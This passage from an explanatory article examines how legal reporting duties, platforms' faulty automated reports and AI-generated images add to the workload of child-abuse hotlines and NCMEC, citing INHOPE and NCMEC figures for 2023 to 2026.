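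According to INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), 28 percent of the records that hotlines exchanged in 2025 were new and needed an analyst's review. That is about 1.3 million records, or 6,100 for each of the 220 analysts in INHOPE's network, which is fewer than 30 per working day. That load would be manageable, though unpleasant, if it were shared evenly, but one country's hotline handled most of the records.

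The network became slower at passing information to the police. The police received 53 percent of addresses within a day in 2025, down from 72 percent in 2024, and the share that took more than a week rose from 4 to 23 percent. INHOPE links the delays to forums and uncooperative hosting locations, but does not attribute them to generated images. It also notes that staff record these times by hand, so real transfers may be faster than recorded.

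There also seems to be no published measurement of how long analysts or police spend deciding whether a child in an image is real. INHOPE says that synthetic imagery complicates classification and adds to hotlines' workload, but it doesn't give hours. There is no public count of cases waiting in police backlogs because of such images. Officials have said since at least 2024 that police waste time on children who do not exist. This is plausible, but the claim still depends on their descriptions.

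### Where the extra work comes from

Legal reporting duties have added many reports. Platforms sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023, before the REPORT Act made them compulsory, and 105,877 in 2025. Reports of online enticement, which the act also made compulsory, rose by about 850,000 in a year, or 156 percent, to 1.4 million. That increase is more than twice the number of AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon.

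The new law may not explain the whole rise in reports, because offenders may also be approaching more children. Financial sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a child's pictures unless they are paid, explains little of the rise. NCMEC received 137 sextortion reports a day in 2025, 37 percent more than the year before, or about 13,500 more over the year. The new reporting duty probably explains most of the rise, and NCMEC says the law affected both categories.

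Those reports add work, but NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had seldom reported. Congress added the duties to report trafficking and enticement without saying what a report must contain, and Meta's 1.2 million flawed reports fall in these two categories. Enticement happens in conversation, so someone at NCMEC or in a police unit has to read the messages. A report that omits much of the chat still takes time to review and may be of no use to investigators.

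Automated moderation has added unnecessary reports. NCMEC says Meta did not deal with false positives from its "adult classifier", which looks for users who may be lying about their age. If the software mistakes an adult for a child, it could flag a lawful conversation as a suspected crime. Meta has since changed its process to ensure that the conduct it reports meets the legal threshold. TikTok told NCMEC that it had other priorities and could not say when it would fix its irrelevant reports, but it reduced them significantly after Grassley's letters.

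Some bad reports of this kind have causes other than AI. Amazon's mistakes came from hash matching, an older technique, with a loose threshold. Grindr's reports lacked locations because of what the company chose to send. The law also gives companies an incentive to report too much, whatever software they use. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The committee credits his inquiry for the improvement, although xAI had resubmitted its reports in January, three months before he wrote to the company.

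Generated images have so far added the fewest reports. The strain comes more from the time each one takes. An analyst has to look at a new image, decide whether it is a photograph, and consider whether the child is a real person police could find. Someone else may also need to check the label, because the old visual signs of a generated image no longer work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a generated image takes an analyst ten times as long to review as another new image. If 1 percent of the images are generated, total review time rises by 9 percent, which a hotline could probably absorb with a few more staff. At 4 percent, it rises by 36 percent. Hotlines could reach that share soon at the rates of growth that INHOPE and the IWF reported in 2026. The true ratio is unknown, but NCMEC could find it by timing a sample of its analysts' reviews.
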